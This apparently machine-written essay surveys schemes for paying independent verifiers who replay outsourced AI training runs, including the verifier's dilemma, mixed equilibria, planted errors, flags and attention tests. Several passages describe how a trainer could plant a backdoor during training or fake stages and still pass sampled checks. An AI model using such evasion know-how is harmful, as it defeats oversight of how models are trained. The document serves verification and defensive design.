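# Paying independent verifiers of AI training compute

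## What does a verifier of training compute do, and how can it be paid?

A verifier of training compute is an independent party that checks whether someone else trained an AI model as they claim. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, in a long series of small steps. At each step, the computer uses a batch of data to calculate a gradient (roughly, the direction in which to adjust each parameter to improve the model's performance on that batch) and adjusts the parameters accordingly. A run can take a million such steps on expensive chips. The result is a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from the file how it was produced.

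Customers face this problem when they outsource training. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations in fields such as healthcare and finance that hire an outside provider to adapt an open model to their own data. The provider (the trainer, from here on) could skip part of the work and bill for all of it, or insert a backdoor that changes the model's answers in a few chosen cases. Testing the finished model is a weak defence. When Su and colleagues tampered with the training of an image classifier, they changed all ten predictions they had targeted, while its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

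An open network, which sends training work to whoever offers chips, has the same problem, and more of its participants are strangers. Reputation helps little there. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* points out that a newcomer has no reputation until somebody has verified its work or vouched for it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, add the case of models that grade students or score borrowers, who have reason to care how the training went. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, want similar assurance for readers of machine-learning papers, most of whom cannot afford to repeat the training runs.

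Regulators and governments have more at stake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that rivals are doing the same. The report splits that check into two parts, establishing that the declared uses of computing power were as claimed and establishing that there were no undeclared uses.

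A verifier who repeats pieces of a declared run can settle only whether that run took place, not whether another took place elsewhere, however well the payment scheme works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same distinction: partial re-running confirms a declared workload, but ruling out a hidden one requires accounting for the remaining chip-hours. For a company that wants to prove it trained nothing above some size, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that its verified workloads should add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Electrical measurements may also help. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the repeating pattern of training in a facility's power draw, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*,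 does so chip by chip.

### Replay, step by step

In principle, a trainer could supply a mathematical proof that it did the computation, and nobody would need to repeat it. But *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation needed for such a proof at no less than ten thousand times that of the original program. More recently, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, but this is for proving that a particular large model produced a particular reply to a prompt, not for proving training. For training runs, the practical method is still replay, which means doing some of the work again and comparing the results.

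In OVIG, for example, the customer publishes the starting model, the dataset, the training rule, the order of the data, the random seeds and the number of steps before training starts. This fixes every step, so two parties who follow the instructions carry out the same computation.

The trainer then does the run and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters and anything else needed to resume training from that point. The stretch between one checkpoint and the next is a stage, and anyone who has the opening checkpoint can repeat that stage without repeating the rest of the run. When the run is over, the trainer commits to all the checkpoints at once by publishing a Merkle root. To compute the root, the trainer hashes each checkpoint (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes), then hashes those hashes together in pairs,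 and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The trainer can later reveal any single checkpoint and show that it belongs under the published root, but cannot swap it for another.

OVIG also requires each stage to begin with the checkpoint that ended the one before. The first checkpoint must match the published starting model, and the last must match the model that the customer receives. Without these links, a trainer could commit stages from one run and hand over the model from another, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SciCheck*, a separate replay scheme for scientific work.

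The protocol draws the stages to check only after the trainer has committed, using a random number that did not exist at that point, such as the hash of a later block on a blockchain. Nguyen and colleagues considered revealing the draws bit by bit during training, but saw that once all the draws had appeared, the trainer could safely fabricate the rest of the run, knowing that nobody would check it.

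If a trainer has faked a share x of the stages and the verifiers draw k at random, the chance that every draw misses the fraud is at most (1 − x)^k. With a tenth of the run faked and ten draws, that limit is 35%. Nguyen and colleagues found that between 31% and 49% of such runs passed in their experiments, depending on the type of model, and they calculate that 29 draws would catch at least 95% of them. Sampling will almost certainly catch a trainer who fakes half the run, but it is weak against one who tampers with a single stage to plant a backdoor. If verifiers check one stage in twenty, they will miss the tampering 95% of the time.

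For each drawn stage, a verifier loads the opening checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the closing checkpoint that the trainer committed. The two will rarely be identical, even if everyone is honest, because different chips add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the last digits depend on the order. The verifier therefore has to accept differences within some tolerance.

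OVIG sets its tolerance by experiment. Before the job begins, someone replays a short honest stretch of training on a range of chips (Su and colleagues used ten types, from NVIDIA and AMD) and records how much the resulting gradients differ. The largest differences, multiplied by a safety factor of three, become the tolerance. A verifier rejects any stage whose gradient differences exceed it. Su and colleagues compare gradients because a check on the simple distance between two sets of parameters is easier to cheat. They attacked a language model with 4 billion parameters in stages of 2,000 steps, keeping each manipulation just small enough to pass. Every attack succeeded against the parameter-distance check, and none succeeded against OVIG.

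Loose tolerances matter in practice. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' runs, the trainer stopped 35 steps into a 50-step stage. The verifier happened to select that stage to check, which passed because the tolerance for that model was wide.

If the tolerance is too tight, honest trainers can fail the check and lose their reward. Under fixed training settings, and before adding the safety factor, Su and colleagues found false rejections in at most 0.433% of honest checks. When they reused a boundary on a dataset it wasn't calibrated for, the worst rate was 1.1%, even with the safety factor. These rates are per stage, and the trainer collects its reward only if every drawn stage passes. With 25 stages drawn, a 1.1% rate would reject about 24% of honest runs if the errors were independent. Su and colleagues assume a false-rejection rate of 0.5% for a whole task when they calculate payments. That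 looks fair for a boundary calibrated for the job, since the deployed boundary rejected no honest stages in their attack experiments, but optimistic for one reused from another job. Nguyen and colleagues, working with models of at most 500,000 parameters, wrongly rejected 4.4% of honest runs for one of their three model types and none for the others.

The last step is the verdict, which OVIG decides by majority vote. An odd number of verifiers all replay the same drawn stages, and the scheme assumes that most of them are honest. If every stage passes, the trainer receives its reward and gets back the deposit it posted at the start. If any stage fails, the trainer forfeits the reward and some or all of the deposit. In *SEDULity* (2025), a design for an open network, each verifier draws its own few stages, and one who finds a bad stage alerts the others, who then replay it too. This covers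 more of the run for the same effort, but a stage may pass on the report of only one verifier.

Su and colleagues report that all this adds 14.3% to the computing a run needs, not counting the calibration. This assumes five verifiers, 5% of the stages checked, 2,000 steps to a stage, and a modelled run of a million steps that adjusts about 25 million of the language model's parameters. Checking 15% of the stages instead raises the overhead to 42.4%. The 14.3% figure is slightly odd, because five verifiers who each repeat 5% of the run should add 25% if a replayed step takes as much computing as an original one. It implies that a replayed step takes much less. A payer might prefer to budget for 25%.

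Longer stages also reduce the storage bill. Saving every step in this example would have taken 90.6 tebibytes, against 46.5 gibibytes with stages of 2,000 steps, though each verifier still has to download about 4.5 gibibytes of evidence. Liu and Sharma reduce the verifier's work further with software that takes a quick fingerprint of the model at every update and replays training only occasionally. It lengthened the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%.

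### Verde's referee

In Verde, the client gives the same job to two parties, and each runs it in full. If their results match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee with very little computing power works out who is wrong.

The referee first asks both parties for the hashes of their checkpoints and finds the earliest one on which they disagree. The parties rerun the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving checkpoints more often, and the process repeats until the dispute is narrowed to a single training step. A step consists of many operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. Both parties list the hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry on which the lists differ. If the parties disagree about what the operation or its inputs should have been, the referee can settle the dispute from the records.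 Otherwise, it recomputes that one operation. With 20 checkpoints per round, the parties have to rerun less than 6% of the training.

The guarantee is attractive because it needs only one honest party, whereas OVIG needs an honest majority. But two full runs take at least twice as much GPU time as one, and the comparison works only if honest parties get identical results, down to the last bit. Arun and colleagues achieve this with a software library that forces every chip to add in the same order. On one data-centre GPU, the library made training a model with a billion parameters 67% slower, so two runs would take more than three times as much GPU time as an ordinary one. On an older chip, the slowdown was 374%. The version they tested also handled only one GPU per party, which rules out large runs.

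Gensyn, the company behind Verde, describes a cheaper variant in which one party trains the model and a single verifier repeats one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints. This is also a form of replay, and Verde's procedure is used only if the two disagree.

The schemes require different work from the checker, which matters for how it can be paid. In the full version of Verde, the second party has to produce a complete result of its own. A verifier in OVIG returns a yes or a no, and it can easily say yes without doing any work. Arun and colleagues leave incentives for future work, and Su and colleagues say that mechanism design is not their main contribution.

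### Fees, returns and bonds

The unit of work is a verification task, which is one assignment to one verifier, usually to replay a few randomly drawn stages. Doing the task properly has a checking cost, C, which is mostly the cost of chip time.

Under a **fixed fee**, the verifier receives a set sum, f, for each task it completes, whatever its verdict. OVIG pays its committee roughly this way, with a fee that at least covers the committee's costs.

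A **stake-based return** comes from proof-of-stake blockchains, where participants lock up capital to take part. The verifier locks up a stake S and earns a yearly rate y on it, so its yearly income is y × S. A verifier with twice another's stake earns twice as much, even if both replay the same stages. Zhao and colleagues liken such returns to income from capital rather than work, and consider this a drawback.

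With a **bonded fee**, the verifier earns a fee f for each task and must post a stake, on which it earns nothing. The capital cost, r, is the return the staked money could have earned elsewhere.

A stake can therefore serve both as a deposit that its owner can lose and as the basis for pay. If somebody proves a fault, the network takes part or all of the stake, which is called slashing. Staking networks commonly use the same capital for both purposes, but neither requires the other. A network could pay a return on capital that it never slashes, while under a bonded fee, capital can be slashed but earns no return.

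The deposit in OVIG comes from the trainer, not the verifiers, and serves only as money the trainer can lose. Su and colleagues' figures show that a larger deposit can make up for less checking. If the committee examines only 1% of the stages, the trainer must deposit about $2,436 to make cheating unprofitable. The sum falls to $493 at 5% and $181 at 15%. Zhao and colleagues find a similar tradeoff. The number of stages their scheme has to check grows slowly with the length of the run if there is no stake, but need not grow at all if the stake is about the size of the reward. A stake could deter verifiers in the same way, provided that somebody can prove a verifier's fault.

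An invented verifier will serve as the example from here on. None of its figures comes from a real network.

| Quantity | Symbol | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Checking cost per task | C | $100 |
| Fixed fee per task | f | $125 |
| Stake | S | $10,000 |
| Capital cost | r | 5% a year |
| Standby cost | F | $500 a year |
| Tasks that arrive | n | 40 a year |

The $100 represents a much larger job than the one in OVIG, where the whole committee's work cost $6.20 at a 5% sampling rate. The standby cost is what the verifier spends to stay ready, for example by maintaining a machine and its software, whether or not any tasks arrive. The rate of return y and the detection chance q have no assumed values because they depend on how the payer designs the scheme. The detection chance is the probability that somebody catches a verifier who has skipped a check.

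## Why would a paid verifier skip the check?

The verifier in the running example receives $125 for a task that costs $100 to do properly. It keeps $25 if it replays the stages, but all $125 if it replays nothing and reports that every stage passed. If the trainer was honest, both reports are the same, so a payer who sees only the report will pay the same for either. A stake-based return doesn't change this, because the stake earns the same whether or not the verifier spends the $100. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking the answers that AI models produce on an open network, lists the lazy verifier among the attacks it must resist.

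Laziness alone would be an ordinary supervision problem. The verifier's dilemma is harder, because effective checking removes the reason to check. When verifiers check reliably, trainers have no reason to cheat, so the checks find nothing and verifiers may as well stop. Once they stop, trainers have a reason to cheat again.

Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena described the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015), which is about blockchain miners, who race to add the next block of transactions. The winner collects a reward, and the others are supposed to check the new block, unpaid, before they build on it. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017), Teutsch and Reitwießner explain that a miner who stops to check a complicated block falls behind in the race, while one who skips the check may waste effort building on a block that everyone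 else rejects. They blame the dilemma for a split in the Bitcoin blockchain in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the network.

Bitcoin can usually tolerate the problem because its checks take little computing. Finding a valid hash takes a great many attempts and checking it takes one, as *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) points out, whereas checking a language model's answer takes almost as much computing as producing it. Replaying a stage of training also takes roughly as much computing as running it the first time.

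Teutsch and Reitwießner reject two obvious remedies. Paying for each check attracts verifiers but gives them no reason to look carefully, and raising the fee doesn't change that. Paying only for errors found gives them a reason to look, but only if they expect errors. *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, a forum summary of the computer scientist's argument, compares this to policing, saying "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." Zhao and colleagues formalized both objections as theorems about training.

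### Pass-or-fail reports

Their Theorem 5.2 applies when verifiers can report only "success" or "fail" and an honest check costs anything at all. No payment scheme then has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the trainer and all the verifiers are honest. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own choice, and "pure-strategy" means that nobody chooses at random.

Suppose such an equilibrium exists, and consider one verifier while the trainer and all the other verifiers behave honestly. An honest check of an honest run always ends in "success". If this verifier reports "success" without checking, it sends the same report, so it receives the same payment and saves the cost of the check. It therefore gains by skipping the check, which contradicts the assumption that nobody could gain by changing their behavior.

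Zhao and colleagues' result covers schemes in which the payment depends on every verifier's report and on what the trainer really did, so even a payer who later learns the whole truth about the run can't repair the scheme. A larger stake doesn't help either, because slashing requires a proven fault, and a verifier who approves an honest run without checking it has still given the correct verdict. In the running example, this means the detection chance q is zero on every honest run. *Looking for Attention* (2025) similarly argues that the dilemma persists in blockchain services even where the penalties for detected fraud are heavy.

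The theorem assumes that honest runs always pass, but replay with a tolerance can reject them. Where pay depends on agreeing with the majority, these false rejections further weaken the incentive to check, because a verifier who checks will occasionally fail an honest stage and be outvoted. A verifier can avoid this by always reporting "success".

The payer can get around the theorem by asking for a report that only someone who did the work could write, or by planting errors for verifiers to find. Without these measures, verifiers have a reason to check only if some cheating remains.

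### Bounties for rare offences

Theorem 5.3 deals with bounties. Let v₀ be what a verifier expects to earn when a run passes, and v₊ the most it can earn by catching a cheat. Checking one stage costs M/T, the cost of the whole run divided by the number of stages. If a fraction ε of trainers cheat, the verifier's chance of catching one is at most ε, so checking can add no more than ε(v₊ − v₀) to its pay. The verifier therefore does best to check nothing whenever

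ε < M / (T(v₊ − v₀)).

Any fixed bounty gives verifiers too little reason to check once cheating is rare enough. Doubling the bounty halves the rate of cheating below which verifiers stop checking, but no fixed bounty brings that rate to zero.

Above the threshold, a verifier may still do only part of the job. Suppose the $100 task consists of ten stages at $10 each, the payer adds a $10,000 bounty for catching a cheat, and cheating trainers fake a tenth of their stages. If 2% of trainers cheat, the first stage the verifier checks has a 0.2% chance of exposing one, which is worth $20. The second is worth $18, because the first may already have exposed the fraud. The eighth is worth only $9.57, less than the $10 it costs to check, so the verifier replays seven stages and invents results for the other three. If fewer than 1% of trainers cheat, it replays none.

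Zhao and colleagues found the same partly lazy behaviour in a numerical analysis. Each of five verifiers was supposed to check 50 of 1,000 stages for an expected reward of twice the cost of checking. A majority vote decided who earned the reward. Four of the verifiers were honest, and trainers who cheated faked a tenth of the run. When every trainer was honest, the fifth verifier did best by checking nothing. Even when a substantial share of trainers cheated, it had little reason to check more than 20 to 30 stages.

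Under the sampling formula, a verifier catches such a trainer about 88% of the time with 20 draws and 99.5% of the time with 50, so the last 30 draws add little to the verifier's income. They matter more to the payer, because stopping at 20 cuts the chance of finding a single tampered stage from 5% to 2%.

### When both sides act at random

If honesty all round is unstable, game theory predicts that trainers will cheat some of the time and verifiers will check some of the time. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, worked out how often. Their subject is the optimistic rollup, a service that processes blockchain transactions elsewhere and posts only the results to the main chain. Whoever posts a result puts down a deposit, and others have a limited time to challenge it. That party corresponds to the trainer, and a challenger to the verifier. Besides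 the checking cost C, the game has three quantities:

- R is the trainer's deposit, which goes to a verifier who catches it cheating, so it is both the fine and the bounty.
- L is the verifier's loss if cheating goes undetected, for example its stake.
- U is the trainer's gain if cheating goes undetected.

Each cell gives the verifier's payoff first and the trainer's second.

| | Trainer cheats | Trainer is honest |
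|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | R − C, −R | −C, 0 |
| Verifier skips | −L, U | 0, 0 |

In every cell of the payoff table, one side would do better by switching. If the trainer cheats, the verifier prefers to check (assuming that C is less than R + L). If the verifier checks, the trainer prefers to be honest. But once the trainer is honest, the verifier prefers to skip the check, and the trainer then prefers to cheat again. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its two options.

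Let π be the probability that the trainer cheats and α the probability that the verifier checks. On average, checking earns the verifier πR − C and skipping earns it −πL. These are equal when

π = C / (R + L).

Cheating earns the trainer (1 − α)U − αR on average, while honesty earns it nothing extra. These are equal when

α = U / (R + U).

A fraud succeeds when the trainer cheats and the verifier skips, so its probability is

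π(1 − α) = CR / ((R + L)(R + U)).

A fixed fee would change none of these formulas, because the verifier would receive it whether it checked or skipped.

Mamageishvili and Felten tried figures they consider realistic for a rollup: $1 to check a claim, a $1 million deposit, a $100,000 stake for the verifier and $1 billion to steal. With these figures, the verifier checks 99.9% of claims, and a fraud succeeds about once in 1.1 billion claims.

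The result looks less reassuring for training. Suppose that checking costs $100 and the verifier stakes $10,000, as in the running example, and that the trainer also deposits $10,000 and can gain $50,000 by faking the run. The trainer then cheats in 0.5% of runs, the verifier checks 83% of them, and about one run in 1,200 is a successful fraud. The true rate may be higher, because a faked training run may never be discovered, whereas the theft of a rollup's funds is obvious and shows everyone that the verifiers failed. If the fraud is never discovered, a careless verifier loses nothing, so L is zero and the rate of successful fraud doubles to one run in 600.

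In *opML*, Conway, So and colleagues (2024) derive the same cheating probability for machine-learning computations. They note that if a trainer cheats slightly less often than C/(R + L), a rational verifier never checks, so nobody catches the trainer.

### Larger bounties and more verifiers

In this equilibrium, a larger bounty makes verifiers check less, because R is in the denominator of the checking probability. It takes less checking to keep a trainer indifferent when it has more to lose. If the deposit in the training example rises from $10,000 to $50,000, the trainer cheats in 0.17% of runs instead of 0.5%, but the verifier checks only 50% of runs instead of 83%. The two effects cancel exactly, so one run in 1,200 is still a successful fraud.

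The probability of a successful fraud rises with the deposit, R, until R reaches √(UL), then falls. *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators*, a forum post in which Mamageishvili and Felten summarise their paper, lists a larger deposit among the ways to make failure less likely. This is true only once R exceeds √(UL), which is $10 million in their rollup example, ten times the deposit they assume. The deposit would have to be raised above $100 million before frauds succeeded less often than they do at $1 million.

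Much of the oddity comes from using one sum as both fine and bounty. Li separates them in *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms*. In Li's game, the probability of cheating is the checking cost divided by the bounty, and the probability of checking is the trainer's gain divided by its fine. A larger bounty therefore reduces cheating without changing the rate of checking, while a larger fine reduces checking. Li assumes that the bounty comes out of the fine, however, so it can't exceed the fine.

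Adding verifiers also makes each of them check less. In Mamageishvili and Felten's game, the verifiers who report a fraud share the deposit equally, and with n verifiers each one checks with probability

α = 1 − (R / (R + U))^(1/n).

In the rollup example, a lone verifier checks 99.9% of claims. With two verifiers, each checks 96.8%; with six, 68.3%; and with twelve, about 44%. The chance that nobody checks a claim stays at R/(R + U), or about 0.1%, however many verifiers there are. Twelve verifiers together run more than five checks per claim on average, but they are no more likely to catch a fraud than one verifier.

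Meanwhile, cheating becomes more common, because verifiers who expect to split the bounty need more fraud to make checking worthwhile. With one verifier, the trainer cheats on 0.9 claims in a million. For twelve, the paper gives 3.4 in a million in its text and 5.3 in a million in its table. The two figures appear to assume different penalties for a verifier who stays silent while another reports the fraud. The formula yields the first if that penalty is $100,000 and the second if it is zero. Mamageishvili and Felten describe the penalty as smaller than the verifier's $100,000 stake, perhaps much smaller, so the table's figure fits their model better. On that figure, about five frauds succeed per billion claims, nearly six times as many as with one verifier. (The text gives a failure probability about a thousand times higher, but this seems to be the chance that a trainer cheats and somebody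 catches it.)

Mamageishvili and Felten conclude that a rollup should have as few verifiers as possible, while allowing for some to be offline. That advice suits systems in which one honest challenger is enough, but it is poorly suited to OVIG, where the verdict depends on a majority of the committee having done the check.

Li also claims that, with enough verifiers, there is an equilibrium in which every trainer cheats and nobody checks. This looks like a mistake, because under Li's own payoffs a lone verifier who started checking would collect the whole reward, which is more than the check costs.

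### What the models leave out

In these games, everyone acts only for money. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their model, because some participants are altruistic or care about their reputations. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, adds that frequent users may run a verifier to protect their own transactions or to get the data. Landis also observes that the dilemma had not yet become a practical problem for rollups, because they had not yet let outsiders post results.

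People disagree about how far to rely on goodwill. Li notes that rollups seem to work, but also that Arbitrum, a leading one, came to assume in its documentation that at least one well-behaved verifier is active. Ethereum dropped its rewards for reporting violations and left the job to altruists. Teutsch and Reitwießner think a large public system most likely has nobody who will loyally donate computing without an incentive. Their doubt seems to apply more strongly to training, where each voluntary check might cost $100 instead of $1.

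Altruistic verifiers don't necessarily make the others honest. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) models a voting committee with altruistic, self-interested and faulty members. In the standard protocols it covers, there is almost always a stable equilibrium in which self-interested members leave the checking to others. A few altruists could still protect a scheme like SEDULity, in which one alarm triggers a wider check, but they can't outvote a majority that doesn't check.

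A customer that will depend on the trained model has its own reason to check. Li adds such a verifier to the game. The harm it would suffer from fraud gives it more incentive to check, as a larger bounty would, so cheating becomes rarer but doesn't stop.

Reputation fits the models less well. A training company caught cheating would lose customers as well as its deposit, which in Li's formulas amounts to a larger fine. Under those formulas, verifiers would then check less, trainers would cheat as often as before, and more frauds would succeed. It is hard to believe that a firm with a reputation to protect would cheat just as often, which is a reason to distrust the exact percentages. They depend on each side knowing the other's costs and gains and adjusting how often it cheats or checks to match. A verifier's reputation is a weaker safeguard than a trainer's, because a verifier that approves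 an honest run without checking it never looks wrong.

Some trainers cheat for reasons other than money. Zhao and colleagues cite an intern whom ByteDance sued over an attack on its language-model training, and a government that wanted to evade a treaty might care just as little about losing a deposit. Against such trainers, Zhao and colleagues rely on the chance of detection. If a run has 1,000 stages and a verifier checks 50, their bound puts the trainer's chance of passing that verifier below 5% only if the trainer fakes about 120 stages or more. The bound also assumes that the verifier does all its checks. Under a bounty, verifiers decide how much to check based on how often trainers cheat on average, so a lone saboteur among thousands of honest trainers may well face verifiers who have stopped checking.

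## How can the payer tell that a check was done?

If nearly every trainer is honest, real fraud will almost never expose a lazy verifier, so the payer needs another way to catch one. The chance of detection, q, depends on the method the payer chooses. In the running example, a verifier who skips the check saves $100. Its expected loss is q times whatever it would lose if caught, which might be the $125 fee, the year's return on its stake or the $10,000 stake itself. Neither a fixed fee nor a stake-based return detects skipped checks, so the payer needs a detection method with either one.

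### Planted errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, Truebit, lets users of the Ethereum blockchain outsource long computations, and it plants errors in some of them for verifiers to find. It does this by occasionally requiring whoever is doing a computation to submit a wrong answer. For that task alone, it pays for a wrong answer and penalises a right one. A verifier who spots the forced error wins a jackpot. Verifiers can't tell which tasks contain forced errors, so they have a reason to check every task even when nobody is cheating.

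In Mamageishvili and Felten's game, a verifier always checks if false claims arrive more often than C/(R + L), where C is the cost of checking, R is the bounty, and L is the verifier's loss if it misses a false claim. No rational trainer would keep making false claims that often, but the payer could post them itself. If a check costs $100 and the bounty and the loss are $10,000 each, the payer would have to plant false claims in just over one run in 200. A verifier who approved everything would be wrong only on those runs, so q would be about 0.5%.

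The bounties would then average about $50 a task, half the cost of checking. Once signed up, the verifier would still check, because skipping would lose it about $50 a task in stake. But it would do better not to sign up unless the payer added a fee of at least $50 a task. A jackpot of $20,000 would cover the cost of checking with no fee or penalty, but at 40 tasks a year, the verifier in the running example would meet a forced error only about once in five years.

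Teutsch and Reitwießner accept that the jackpots have to be enormous, and they call the attraction of forced errors the "Achilles' heel" of their system. A large jackpot tempts people to try to win it without doing the checking. Someone ordered to submit a wrong answer might tip off a friend, and someone who really cheated might claim that the error was forced.

For training, convincing bait is also expensive. Zhao and colleagues point out that if most stages of a planted run are genuine, somebody has to pay for a lot of training that serves no other purpose. If most are fake, the run is cheap to produce, but a verifier will probably expose it by replaying one stage and then has no reason to replay the rest. The payer could instead plant one bad stage in a customer's real run, but every later stage would build on it and the customer might receive a damaged model.

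### Flags in the training run

In Zhao and colleagues' capture-the-flag protocol, the trainer plants flags in the training run. A random seed determines how each stage of training shuffles its data, and the protocol allows three seeds for every stage, a normal one and two alternatives. The trainer secretly picks a share of the stages at random, say a fifth, and trains each of them with one of the alternative seeds. These stages are the flags, and they don't harm the model because they are still proper training on the same data in a different order.

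The trainer commits to its list of flags at the same time as its checkpoints. Five verifiers then replay the same randomly drawn stages and label each one as normal, as the first or second kind of flag, or as invalid if the checkpoints don't match their hashes. They submit sealed labels, and nobody reveals anything until all the labels are in.

To label a stage, a verifier first replays it with the normal seed. If the result matches the trainer's, the verifier labels the stage normal. If not, it picks one of the alternative seeds at random and replays the stage again. It reports the flag for that seed if the result matches, and the other flag if it doesn't. It has no reason to run a third replay, because it expects cheating to be rare.

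Using two kinds of flag gives verifiers a reason to run the second replay, because a verifier who guesses which kind it is will be wrong half the time. If there were only one kind, almost any stage that failed the normal replay would be a flag, so verifiers could report a flag without running the second replay. A trainer could then pass off a faked stage as a flag.

A faked stage still has an even chance of going undetected when a verifier replays it. Suppose the trainer lists the stage as the first kind of flag. Neither alternative seed produces a match, so a verifier who tries the first seed reports the second kind of flag and contradicts the trainer, while one who tries the second seed reports the first kind and agrees with the trainer. The payer needs more draws to make up for this. With 50 draws, a trainer who fakes a tenth of the run passes up to 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.5%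 if every replay of a faked stage exposed it.

A verifier earns a reward for each flag it names correctly and nothing for a normal stage. For each wrong label it pays a penalty of twice the reward. Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 6.6 gives the conditions under which honest checking is then the only way to make money. Suppose that 20% of the stages are flags and that replaying a stage costs 0.08 of the reward, which makes the reward worth 12.5 stage costs. If the trainer and the other verifiers are honest, a verifier can expect the following for each stage, measured in stage costs:

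| What the verifier does | Average pay | Average cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays as the protocol requires | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Replays once, then guesses the kind of flag | −1.25 | 1 | −2.25 |
| Reports "normal" without replaying | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Reports the first kind of flag without replaying | −21.25 | 0 | −21.25 |

Honest work takes an average of 1.2 replays per stage, because four stages in five need one replay and the fifth needs two. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives 1.1, apparently because of an algebra error, but their timings fit the higher figure.

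With the corrected cost, the theorem guarantees that honest checking is the best choice if fewer than about 3.5% of trainers cheat (3.7% with the printed formula). This limit is conservative, since the inequalities in the proof hold up to about 4.9%. Cheating weakens the scheme because an honest verifier who checks a faked stage chooses at random between two wrong labels, and is penalized if the majority chose the other one. Bounties for real fraud, by contrast, stop working when cheating is too rare.

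In the running example, with ten stages at $10 each, the reward would be $125 per flag. An honest verifier would earn $250 on average for work that costs $120. A verifier who called every stage normal would escape detection only if none of the ten was a flag, which happens 11% of the time, so q would be 89%. The payer could cut the reward to just over $60 and still cover the cost of honest work, but a smaller reward lowers the share of cheating trainers that the scheme can tolerate.

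Zhao and colleagues tested the protocol on two image classifiers, one trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and the other on CIFAR (small photographs). Each run had 1,000 stages, and each of the five verifiers checked between one and 50 of them. The trainers tried six kinds of attack. Five never worked, including handing in a model trained earlier, inventing checkpoints and altering the training settings. The sixth, faking only part of the run, sometimes worked. When each verifier checked 50 stages, they caught almost all of these partial fakes. When each checked ten or more, a trainer lost money unless it had done at least 90% of the stages honestly.

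One verifier took 171 seconds to check 50 stages of an honest run, or 5% of the stages. Training the model took 2,782 seconds, so one verifier's check took 6.1% of the training time, and five verifiers add about 31%. To check the larger model, each verifier also had to download 658 megabytes, or 18% of the data that training that model generated.

The models were very small. The larger took up 163 megabytes, which is about 41 million parameters at four bytes each, or about a hundredth of the size of the language model in OVIG's tests. A full run lasted 46 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The attacks also came only from trainers, and no experiment tested whether real verifiers would skip work if they could, so the claim that flags keep verifiers honest rests on the theorem.

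### Attention tests

The trainer has to prepare flags during the run. An attention test requires no change to the training, but verifiers have to show afterwards that they know the result.

In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, the trainer holds back its result until the verifiers have had time to respond. Each verifier shares with the trainer a secret number that nobody else can compute. The verifier does the computation, hashes its result together with the secret number, and posts a short message only if the hash falls below a threshold. Hashes are effectively random, so if the threshold is set at 1% of the range, a verifier should respond in 1% of tasks. A verifier that hasn't done the computation can't tell whether it should respond. It can't copy another verifier either, because each has a different secret number.

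Once the result is confirmed, the trainer can expose any verifier who responded wrongly or failed to respond. The trainer receives half of the money that the verifier forfeits, and the protocol destroys the rest. A verifier does best to check every time if the share of tasks that call for a response is greater than

C / (p − c + L),

where p is the payment for a correct response, c is the cost of posting it and L is the stake the verifier would lose. With a $100 check and a $10,000 stake, a response rate just above 1% is enough even if responding earns nothing extra. A lazy verifier who never responds then has a detection chance of about 1% per task.

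*Looking for Attention* describes a system that tests one verifier at a time. A rollup's operator posts each result as a single hash, computed from two others. Occasionally the system picks a verifier at random and gives it a short time to supply those two hashes. Whatever the fee, checking is worthwhile for a verifier if it costs no more than the verifier's chance of facing a test multiplied by the penalty for failing. For ten verifiers who each spend about 14 cents on checking every ten minutes, a penalty of $498 is enough if each faces a test about once every 75 days.

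Verifiers in this design learn when they are being tested, so a lazy one could do nothing until then and run the check only when tested. Preventing this in training would require a deadline shorter than the time a replay takes. Mamageishvili and Felten avoid the problem because a verifier in their version has to finish the computation to learn whether it must respond.

*Proof of Diligence*, by Sheng, Rana and colleagues, turns the test into a lottery. Verifiers, called watchtowers, rerun a rollup's transactions and hash the record of every intermediate state. Each watchtower combines this hash with its own secret key to produce a number between zero and one, along with a proof that it used the right key. If the number is low enough, the watchtower publishes it and collects a bounty. The threshold rises with the watchtower's share of the total stake, so watchtowers with larger stakes win more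 often, but only if they do the work. With ten equal stakes, each watchtower wins about one time in five under the paper's settings, so the bounty has to be more than five times the cost of checking.

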